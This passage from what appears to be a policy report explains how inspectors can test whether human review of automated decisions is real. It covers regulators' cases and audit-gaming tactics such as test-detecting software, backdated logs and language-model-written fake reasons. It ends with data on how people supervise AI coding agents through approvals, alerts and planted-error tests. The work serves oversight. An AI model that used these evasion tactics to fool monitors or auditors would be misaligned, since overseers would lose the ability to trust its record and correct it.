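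The ICO also excludes what employers call "kill questions", such as whether an applicant has the legal right to work in the UK. In its view, software that rejects everyone who answers "no" applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone, so there is no "decision" for a person to be involved in. Other authorities may treat such rules differently. According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), Finland's data protection ombudsman found in 2019 that the lender Svea Ekonomi had made automated decisions under Article 22 when it excluded credit applicants based only on an age threshold.

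The two positions may be compatible, because a right to work is a legal condition of the job, whereas age is weak evidence of whether someone can repay a loan. But an employer could call almost any cut-off a fixed rule, including a minimum score. An inspector should ask where each rule came from and whether the law or the job requires it.

### How strong are the ICO's findings?

The ICO states that its findings came from voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". It named no employers or tools, and it examined how organisations worked rather than what happened to candidates. The report doesn't show how many people the tools wrongly rejected or what share of UK employers have the same problem.

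The employers also chose to take part. Companies that knew their managers ignored most applications had good reason to decline, so the problem could be more common among those that did. On the other hand, the ICO set out to scrutinise major employers, which may receive more applications per manager than most employers. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc, which sells background checks, ran the survey, so its results offer only modest support.

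Still, employers volunteered evidence that undermined their own description of the process. An organisation that believes it complies will often hand over a training slide or a dashboard without realising what it reveals. The ICO only had to compare how managers were supposed to handle the lowest scores with how they probably did, which didn't require access to source code.

Before it spoke to employers, the ICO had audited companies that make recruitment tools. It published the results in November 2024, with almost 300 recommendations. Some of the tools guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from details such as their names. The auditors also warned that employers could use suitability scores to make decisions rather than support them, although many makers had not designed or marketed their tools for that purpose. By 2026, the ICO had concluded that employers were using the scores to make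 decisions.

An audit of a tool maker can establish whether the dashboard displays a candidate's answers next to the score, but not whether a manager at another company reads them. An inspector of a deployer therefore shouldn't accept the maker's audit report as evidence of the deployer's oversight. The maker may still be worth contacting, because if it hosts the software, its servers may record how often each customer's staff open the file of a candidate marked red.

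### The Dutch tax administration

The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, uses automated tools to select tax returns and other cases for extra attention. In April 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens placed it under a five-year supervision arrangement. The arrangement includes both guidance and monitoring, according to *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), a letter to parliament from the state secretary for finance.

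In March 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sent the tax administration written questions about its tools. Its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) set out the findings that August. The tax administration had more than 100 selection tools in use, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. Developers had used machine learning for only a few of them. The tax administration reported human intervention for over three-quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%, and it didn't know for a few.

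These figures count tools for which someone answered "yes" on a form. They don't show what staff did with the selected returns. The authority noticed that departments seemed to interpret another question, about how they had chosen the selection criteria, in different ways. Some apparently described an expert team's work as "general experience", while others described it as a scientific or legal basis. The answers about human intervention could easily vary in the same way. The authority told the tax administration to examine whether the intervention was meaningful, rather than trying to settle the matter itself.

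The lack of a human reviewer isn't always a breach. Selecting a return for an ordinary manual check normally has no significant effect on the taxpayer, even if it takes some of their time, so no person has to approve the selection. The test is whether a person makes a real assessment before the tax bill changes. However, the effects can build up if the same people are selected repeatedly. The authority gives the example of chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes and high medical deductions, whom the same rules might select year after year. An inspector therefore has to find the point at which the system's output starts to affect someone, and check who acts before that point.

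The letter that accompanied these findings, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), urged the tax administration to produce a plan by 1 December for testing all its tools against the law. An internal note from September, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), explained to the state secretary that the authority could not establish from the available information whether the tax administration complied with Article 22.

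The tax administration delivered the plan on time. In a letter of 23 February 2026, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called the plan a solid basis for improvement. The tax administration aims to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and then fix any faults. The authority warned that delays could lead to heavier enforcement.

It also objected to the plan's definition of meaningful human intervention. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, the definition relied heavily on whether the reviewer can judge if the system was right to select a case. The authority wanted the tax administration to look at how it organises the review as well, including whether the reviewer has all the relevant data, understands roughly how the tool selects cases and can change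 the outcome. The objection is a good one, because under the tax administration's definition, review by an official who sees that the tool is wrong but has no power to correct the result could count as meaningful intervention.

The plan has a similar weakness in its quality checks. A central team of experts will take samples to see whether departments carry out the tests and weigh the answers consistently. But every department could make the same mistake, such as accepting a manager's statement that staff check each return. The authority has asked for structural checks on the substance of the tests and plans follow-up checks of its own. The value of both will depend on whether anyone opens individual tax files.

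The authority's next assessment covers 2024 to mid-2026. The state secretary called it sharp and clear in *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), the letter presenting it to parliament on 11 November 2026. According to Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026), the tax administration failed on ten of the twelve points checked. One failure was that it still could not show that human intervention was meaningful. In Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), a spokesperson for the tax administration said that getting data protection in order everywhere would take several more years.

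The tax administration also has too few systems that record who looks at which data, which may make the first failing harder to fix. The authority raised this as a security problem, but an inspector would need the same records to check whether an official had opened a taxpayer's file before correcting the return.

Finding that an organisation cannot show oversight is weaker than finding that oversight does not happen. Some of the tax administration's staff may examine returns carefully and leave little record of it. The authority doesn't have to rule this out, because the GDPR requires the organisation to demonstrate its compliance. But the remedy would be better software if officials are careful and their records are poor, and more time or different targets if they approve everything. A few days of observed sessions on the riskiest tools could have given an early indication of which problem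 the tax administration had.

### Uber's fraud team

Uber lost a case in 2023 because it, too, could not prove what its staff contributed. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. It said that a specialist risk team investigated such flags by hand, and that two team members had to agree before anyone was deactivated. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

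On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that its employees' role in deactivating drivers was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody from the company had spoken to the drivers in person before deactivating them. The drivers received standard messages with little detail about what they had supposedly done.

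The two courts heard much the same description of the process, and the appeal depended on how much proof Uber had to supply. To show that its rule requiring two people to agree was a safeguard in practice, Uber could have produced the notes from each investigation, or cases in which the software had flagged a driver and the team had cleared them.

The ruling didn't depend on whether the drivers had committed fraud, and the court didn't measure how often the risk team caught the software's mistakes. An inspector could go further by checking how often the two employees disagreed. If Uber's pairs had never disagreed in thousands of cases, the second employee was probably confirming the first one's answer. The log might also show whether the second employee could see that answer.

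Mike concludes from the ruling and similar decisions that a person without criteria for interpreting the output, or without authority to depart from it, is equivalent to no person at all. He also endorses a stricter test from the legal scholar Claudio Sarra, under which a decision is solely automated unless the organisation can show that someone intervened in the individual case in a way that would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, this test goes too far, because a careful reviewer who agrees with a correct recommendation alters nothing. It works better as a test of whether the reviewer could have changed the outcome. The inspector can ask what the reviewer would have done if the file had contained evidence against the recommendation, and then look for a case where the file contained such evidence.

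In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without properly informing them (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). It was the second-largest penalty under European privacy law.

### When the score has already decided

Uber used its own software and staff, but the *SCHUFA* case involved separate companies. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan, and banks use this score when they decide whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

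The Court of Justice relied on the referring German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. It did not itself investigate how bank staff used the scores. An inspector can check this from a bank's records. If 1,000 people with poor scores applied for loans last year and the bank lent to four of them, its loan officers would struggle to show they were deciding for themselves. If it lent to 200, the inspector would want to know what persuaded the officers to approve those loans.

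If a bank says its officers rarely depart from its scores because the scores are accurate, it still needs evidence that the officers looked at something besides the score, such as the applicant's current payslips.

Authorities have sometimes accepted a claim of human involvement. The table lists three decisions that Mike discusses. The last column adds questions an inspector could ask in a similar case.

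| Decision | Human role | What decided the matter | What an inspector could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 2021: a university's proposed exam-monitoring software | Professors would see a score for likely cheating and decide whether to investigate | The professors had no guidance on interpreting the score, so they might confirm it as a rule | Once the software is in use, how many high scores do professors dismiss? |
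| Spain, 2021: CaixaBank's customer profiles | Employees used the profiles in decisions on credit and prices | The authority accepted that employees exercised independent judgment | How often do employees offer terms that differ from those the profile suggests? |
| Spain, 2022: Grindr's content moderation | Employees analysed automated signals before removing content or blocking accounts | The authority accepted that employees analysed the signals first | How many signals does each employee handle in an hour? |

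The Portuguese authority could rule on the proposal before any professor had used the software because the missing guidance was already visible. A regulator assessing an AI system before launch can likewise ask what would count as a reason to disagree with the system. If nobody can answer, the people reviewing its outputs probably won't be able to either.

Mike doubts that, after *SCHUFA*, the Grindr decision would be enough for platforms that moderate millions of items a day, because the authority would now have to ask whether employees had a real opportunity to reach a different conclusion. CaixaBank avoided Article 22, but the Spanish authority still fined it €6 million, partly for not telling customers enough about the profiles.

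### Facebook's privacy assessments

Authorities sometimes leave much of the checking to outside assessors, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did in its first privacy settlement with Facebook. The resulting 2012 order required the company to run a privacy programme and to hire an independent professional to assess it every two years for 20 years. These assessments covered privacy controls in general, not human review of AI output, but what the assessor accepts as proof is a problem in both cases.

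The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017. It concluded that Facebook's controls worked effectively enough to provide reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

In December 2015, *The Guardian* reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. A researcher's personality quiz had collected information about the people who installed it and their friends. Facebook later estimated that this could have affected up to 87 million people. Most of the collection took place before the period that PwC assessed, but Facebook's response fell within it. Facebook demanded that the data be deleted and accepted written certifications that it had been. In 2018, journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica had kept some of it.

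PwC based its opinion on a description of the privacy programme supplied by Facebook's management, under the heading "Management's Assertion". An assessor who starts from such a description can confirm that every listed control works without asking whether the list leaves out the main risk. In its 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook had generally relied on outside developers agreeing to its terms when they registered an app, and had not vetted them before giving them access to users' data. A test of whether that kind of control operates would find that it does whenever a developer clicks "agree", even if nobody has vetted the developer.

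The FTC's 2019 settlement imposed a $5 billion penalty and rewrote the assessor's duties. The new order took effect in 2020:

- The FTC has to approve the assessor whom Facebook chooses.
- The assessor must judge how effective the programme is and identify gaps and weaknesses in it.
- The assessor must list the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind the conclusions, and explain why that evidence is sufficient.
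- No finding may rely primarily on assertions by Facebook's management.

In May 2023, the FTC said that the assessor working under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. The contrast with PwC's favourable opinion is encouraging, but the new rules on evidence may not explain it. The 2020 order also demanded much more of the programme itself, so there were more ways to fall short, and a different firm did the work after a public scandal. Facebook's parent company, Meta, still pays the assessor.

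A deployer may show an inspector a report in which a consultant concludes that the deployer's human oversight is effective. The inspector can apply the FTC's rule by tracing each conclusion to its evidence. Suppose the consultant read the manual, interviewed the head of the benefits office, and concluded that caseworkers review every proposed refusal. That conclusion still rests only on management's word, so the inspector should ask how many decided cases the consultant examined.

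## How do organisations game audits, and what counters it?

Some organisations deliberately mislead the people who check them. Gaming an audit means improving its result without improving what the auditor came to examine. The table sorts the tactics by what they corrupt. Most documented cases come from factories, cars and pollution control. "Inferred" marks a tactic that people have used elsewhere and could use in AI oversight.

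| What the tactic corrupts | What it could look like in AI oversight | Evidence from AI or other automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The sample | Managers offer their best team, or define the audit so that it leaves out most decisions | Partial: Cigna denies that PxDx is an algorithm, and employers told the ICO that their tools only support decisions, but neither case proves an intent to mislead |
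| The behaviour | The deployer adds staff and lets reviewers slow down during the visit | Inferred from car emissions tests |
| The testimony | Managers rehearse answers with reviewers | Inferred from factory audits |
| The records | Staff backdate reviews or paste in standard reasons | Alleged: a former Cigna doctor said colleagues pasted in nurses' wording, and Cigna said it did not allow rubber-stamping |
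| The metric | Reviewers meet a quota of overrides, or wait out a compulsory delay before approving | Inferred from pollution reports |
| The auditor | The deployer chooses and pays a lenient one | Partial: New York's Comptroller raised possible problems with the independence of auditors who checked hiring tools for bias |

### Steering the inspector

Clothing brands send auditors to the factories that supply them, and a factory that gets a bad report can lose its orders. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021), a report by a non-profit that investigates supply chains, cites cases of managers steering auditors away from the workers with the most to complain about. In India and China, some consultants took auditors to "show factories" instead of the sites they had come to inspect. At almost all the sites Transparentem investigated in India and Myanmar, workers said that adolescents hid or stayed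 away during audits.

A deployer could do the same with reviewers. Suppose an insurer employs 40 people to review an AI system's proposals, and only eight work carefully. If a manager picks five for the inspector to watch, all five can come from those eight. If the inspector picks five at random, all five would be careful reviewers less than once in 10,000 draws. The inspector could also detect the manager's selection from the decision log, because the other 32 reviewers' names would appear against most of the decisions.

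Narrowing an audit's scope is easier than steering the inspector, because it doesn't require keeping anyone out of the inspector's sight. A deployer may say that its tool only ranks applications, or that a matching rule isn't AI, and may sincerely believe it. To avoid this argument, the inspector can define the scope in writing before the audit as every decision for which software produced a score, ranking, flag or recommendation. If the system's provider charges by the case, the inspector can use its invoices to estimate how many decisions the audit should cover.

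### Behaviour that changes under test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run their emissions controls fully only during official tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting the cars with a "defeat device", software that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect a test. On the road, the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

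The laboratory's instruments worked properly, but every test followed the same published routine, which the software could recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

In AI oversight, the software that assigns cases to reviewers could distort an audit by sending every case with a fictional applicant, or every case during an inspection, to the two most careful people in the office. Managers could get a similar result by suspending targets and borrowing staff for the week of the inspection.

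Both methods leave traces. The software's change history would show a distribution rule added shortly before the visit and removed afterwards, and payroll would show the borrowed staff. An inspector should also be suspicious if planted errors reach only a few reviewers.

The best countermeasure is to measure ordinary work, as the West Virginia researchers did. Inspectors can do this with unannounced planted errors and logs from weeks without a visit. The planted cases should share nothing that software could detect, such as a postcode or creation time.

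### Coached workers and double books

Researchers at Cornell University examined 40,458 factory audits and found that about 45% relied on falsified or unreliable information. The share was more than half in China and India, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, so the errors tended to favour the factories.

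Factories that game audits often keep two sets of records, one with the real hours and wages and another for auditors with shorter hours and higher pay. Transparentem reports that the Fair Labor Association, which monitors working conditions, found fake wage records at 40% of the suppliers it audited in 2010. Factories may also coach workers on what to say. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, 40% said they had met workers who seemed to be giving rehearsed answers.

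Transparentem's own evidence comes from interviews at nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. The investigators didn't ask everyone the same questions, so the interviews can't show how common coaching is. Three manufacturing groups in India and two factories elsewhere explicitly denied the findings.

Some auditors get around coaching by asking indirect questions. In Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), one auditor describes asking workers who say they never do overtime whether they visited the pagoda on Sunday. A worker who worked that Sunday may answer "no" without realising that the answer suggests overtime.

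If a manager has told caseworkers to deny having a daily target, an inspector can ask them a harmless question such as "How do you know when you've had a good day?" A caseworker who replies "When I clear 600" has revealed the target.

Workers may also say more when their employer can't identify them. In a survey of workers in India by the auditing firm ELEVATE, 28% reported experiencing sexual harassment, but only 0.8% of the firm's audits there detected inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment. The gap is more striking because the second figure is a share of audits rather than workers. If more than a quarter of workers have experienced harassment, most large factories should have at least one case to find.

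An inspector could send every reviewer a short anonymous survey to complete at home, asking whether anyone told them what to say and whether the workload changed for the visit. In a team of four, even anonymous answers can identify people, so the inspector should combine the results of several teams.

False records are harder to maintain than false testimony, because a forger has to keep every copy consistent. Drug inspectors relied on this at Intas when they pieced together torn slips. If a manager adds reasons to old decisions, the document store and backups may still hold the earlier versions.

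Checking for repeated wording will catch only careless forgers, since a language model can write a different plausible reason for each of 20,000 cases. The inspector should also check when the reasons were entered, because reviewers working through the files would not produce hundreds within a few minutes.

To prevent backdating, the deployer can calculate a digital fingerprint of each day's log and lodge it with an outside body. If anyone later changes a single character, the log will no longer match the fingerprint. This doesn't help if the reviewer's original entry gave a false reason.

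### Results that just clear the threshold

Organisations that know the passing mark can aim for it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors measure pollution at industrial plants and report it to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with readings independent engineers took at the same plants soon afterwards.

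The limit for particles from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit for 73% of plants, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59% did.

Review times can bunch in the same way. Suppose the 20,000-case office responds to criticism of its 11-second median by disabling the "accept" button for the first minute. The median rises to 63 seconds. If the mean is also 63 seconds, the logged times total 350 hours a month, within the 520 paid hours. But a reviewer can open five cases at once, wait a minute and accept them all. An inspector would see times clustered just above 60 seconds however long the file, and several cases open at once under the same login.

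A quota for overrides is also easy to meet. Reviewers could override cases at random, or choose trivial ones, such as a payment date that is wrong by one day. They could also reject a proposal on Friday and let a colleague restore it on Monday. These tactics would appear in the log as overrides clustered at the end of the month, very small changes, or frequent reversals. The override frequency that the EDPS wants reported to management becomes much less useful if managers turn it into a target.

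Audit scores can fail as a measure even without a quota. Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling* describes a case study of two global companies' suppliers in China. Higher scores on the buyers' audits were not associated with better compliance on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security.

Inspectors can make gaming harder by not announcing the threshold they will apply and by using measures that are difficult to fake together. For example, an office can't easily fake a detection rate if the inspector chooses the errors and keeps them secret.

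### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's auditors had a reason to report low readings, because each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and an auditor known to be strict could lose clients. The state's High Court had introduced the system in 1996 with safeguards, but they did not remove this incentive. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

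Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often had not taken all the required readings.

Inspectors can apply the same test to a private audit of AI oversight. In the earlier example, two experts took 200 hours to re-decide 300 cases, so a firm that charged for three days' work can't have done a review of that size.

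Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system, which had four features:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
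3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

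Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some misreporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the limit for chimney particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

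About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual spread of readings). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

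The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on false reports. Water pollution fell clearly, but the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The overall effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit barely rose.

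Because the four changes were tested as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce each other. A higher fee does little if a plant can still pay the auditor on the side, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that this change had its own effect.

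Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the auditors nor the regulator could choose who audited a plant. The same could work for audits of AI oversight, if there are enough competent auditors to choose from. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder, because two benefits experts can honestly disagree about a case, but a second auditor could still repeat a test with planted errors to check the first auditor's result.

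### How much does the client influence the auditor?

The effect of payment looks smaller in factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one large firm in 66 countries. After accounting for lasting differences between factories, such as size and location, it found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, about 5.9 instead of 6.5.

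The number of violations reported also depended on the auditors. Teams reported 4% fewer violations if one member had audited the factory before. Compared with all-male teams, all-female teams reported 6% more violations and mixed teams 7% more. Teams also reported more violations if their best-trained member had taken more courses in auditing skills. Seven more courses meant about one more violation on average.

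Unlike the Gujarat researchers, Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could count only the violations that auditors reported. The 8% may also understate clients' influence, because brands can pressure auditors too. One auditor told Human Rights Watch that she had recorded more than 20 problems at a factory in Myanmar. Her supervisor cut the list to nine because the brand that had hired them wanted the factory to pass.

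Suppliers sometimes press auditors for leniency before hiring them. The owner of an auditing firm said that suppliers call several firms to find out whether each is "strict or flexible", and hint at 50 or 100 further audits for a flexible one. Some auditors also offer to sell the factory advice on fixing the problems they have just found. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, which summarises a review of the research, lists the chance to sell other services among the conditions that make auditors more lenient.

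When a deployer presents a private audit of its oversight, the inspector should ask for every contract between the deployer and the auditor, the names of any audit firms the deployer turned down, and all drafts of the report. If a serious finding in the first draft is missing from the last, the inspector should ask why. If possible, the regulator should choose the next auditor.

Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025) warns that private factory audits could become part of mandatory rules, including those under the EU's corporate due diligence directive, despite the evidence of their failures.

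### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies obtain security certifications such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, an international security standard. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence for both and of sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

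The whistleblower's post, DeepDelver's *Delve*, included leaked reports and alleged that Delve hosted web pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place. According to the blog Development Corporate, 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical mistakes. Delve denied generating the reports.

Delve has left the start-up programme Y Combinator, according to *The Delve Scandal*, a post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor. Delve's departure doesn't establish whether the allegations are true.

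Auditors also use templates, so identical mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than identical text, because anyone who read the text carefully for each client would probably have corrected them. The most serious allegation is that someone wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance. An inspector can check a report on AI oversight for this by asking for its version history and seeing whether the conclusions were written before the auditor saw any cases.

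The case concerns security certificates rather than human oversight, but deployers may soon buy similar certificates for their reviewers. IANS notes that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable. Before relying on an audit result, a deployer should therefore ask what its auditor tested.

### Do harsh audits teach people to hide?

One objection to surprise visits and heavy penalties is that they give an organisation more to lose, and so more reason to conceal its problems. Factory audits provide some support for this. Human Rights Watch found that some managers had told workers they would lose their jobs if an audit went badly. Factories that admitted problems also could not count on help. Transparentem contacted 46 brands about risks of forced labour at factories in Malaysia, including recruitment fees charged to migrant workers. Thirty-four agreed to work on a remedy,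 but only eight contributed money to repay the workers.

In Gujarat, however, stricter checks led plants to pollute less. The regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and unannounced back-checks made it riskier for auditors to protect their clients. Plants could also comply, since many reportedly owned treatment equipment that they left unused to save money. An office with 520 paid hours for 20,000 cases has no similar unused capacity, so its managers may be more tempted to hide the problem.

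More frequent inspections achieved less. In a second part of the experiment, retired officials helped raise inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. But a preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), by the same researchers, found no significant fall in pollution. A later summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a modest improvement in compliance at a high cost, because inspectors had to threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

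Surprise alone may not make audits much more effective. Short and colleagues found that unannounced factory audits uncovered, on average, about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Closer cooperation can make inspectors too lenient. Research cited by Short and colleagues found that government inspectors who deal with the same organisations for a long time tend to give them the benefit of the doubt and impose milder penalties. An inspector whose visit may lead to a fine also can't offer everything airlines promise pilots in return for candour.

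Organisations also learn from what their customers and managers reward. *Cooperation and Punishment* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) points out that many buyers are ambivalent about whether suppliers should prioritise social standards, especially when this might harm other results. A head office that demands both careful review and 600 cases a day is similarly ambivalent. Its caseworkers will probably fake the review, because the case count is harder to fake.

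Inspectors can be strict about evidence and more flexible about remedies. Suppose a deployer would pay €100,000 if it admitted that its reviewers miss most errors, and €1 million if an inspector caught it falsifying the log to hide this. Hiding the problem would cost more on average than admitting it if the chance of getting caught exceeded 10%. If the penalty were €100,000 in both cases, hiding would cost less on average unless discovery were certain.

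Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery, because staff often know about coaching or altered records long before an inspector arrives. The EU's whistleblower directive bans employers from retaliating against people who report breaches of the laws it covers. If a dismissed whistleblower sues, the employer must prove that the dismissal had another cause. The directive covers data protection, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. Since the Act's oversight duties don't apply yet, a caseworker who reports paper oversight now would do better to rely on data protection law.

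Legal protection doesn't remove every reason to stay silent. One garment worker who had experienced sexual harassment told Human Rights Watch that some colleagues wanted to tell the truth but feared that brands would cancel orders and other workers would lose their jobs. Caseworkers at a contractor could similarly fear that speaking up would lose the contract. Collective representation may help. The Conversation cites a separate Cornell analysis in which compliance with safety and labour laws rose significantly when workers could bargain with managers. An inspector should therefore also speak to the staff's union or works council.

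An inspector who receives a tip must avoid revealing its source. If a caseworker identifies three files with altered reasons, the inspector should request several hundred files that include those three.

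## What changes when people supervise AI agents?

The reviewers in the benefits offices judge one recommendation at a time, and no decision takes effect until they click. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to act, for example by searching a database, running code or sending an email. It may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result.

Suppose the 20,000-case office replaces its recommendation system with an agent that collects payslips, writes to employers, recalculates income, and pays, reduces or suspends the benefit. If each case requires 30 actions, the agent takes 600,000 actions a month. The office still pays for 520 hours of review a month, so reviewers would have about three seconds per action if they had to approve them all. The office therefore requires their approval only for the 2,000 suspensions a month, which leaves up to 15 minutes for each. Software monitors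 the other actions and raises alerts, and a supervisor can stop the agent at any time.

### What the inspector counts

A single case may now contain one approval, one ignored alert and 28 actions that nobody saw, so an inspector can learn little from the time someone spent on it. The inspector should first sort all the agent's actions by what allowed them: a person, a standing rule, an automated check or nothing. The inspector should then examine three kinds of event.

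| Event | What to find out | What could mislead the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | How often people reject or change each type of action | People may have told the agent to stop asking, so the riskiest actions never produce a request |
| Interruption | Why the person stepped in, and what the agent had already done | People also stop an agent because it is slow |
| Alert | Who opened it, how soon, and what they changed | Staff may close alerts without looking, or raise the threshold so that fewer appear |

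Alerts need the most follow-up. The inspector can pick 50 at random and trace each one to its outcome, but this covers only the actions the monitor flagged. The inspector also needs to sample actions that raised no alert, because a monitor that misses most errors gives supervisors few alerts to handle.

### Does approving less mean overseeing less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

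Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops. More experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

But the extra interruptions may not make up for the approvals people gave up. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests. If each request has a 3% chance of rejection, a turn with three requests has about a 9% chance of at least one rejection, the same as the experienced users' interruption rate. With ten requests, the chance is 26%. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so many turns probably contain few requests, but the long turns in which an agent can do the most damage may contain many.

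People don't interrupt agents only to correct them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the person already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

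Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for the rise. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step. Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, but a caseworker can't test a benefit decision that way.

The figures show that people can stop approving an agent's actions and still supervise it. They don't show that experienced users catch more of the agent's errors, because nobody counted the errors they missed. Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

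Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the software that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. An inspector who finds a high overall rate of involvement should therefore check the complex tasks separately.

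### What do people catch when the agent asks?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone, like a low override rate, doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they do object, at least when they see the whole task. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so inspectors shouldn't assume that plan reviews catch dangerous steps.

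Anthropic also ran a planted-error test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

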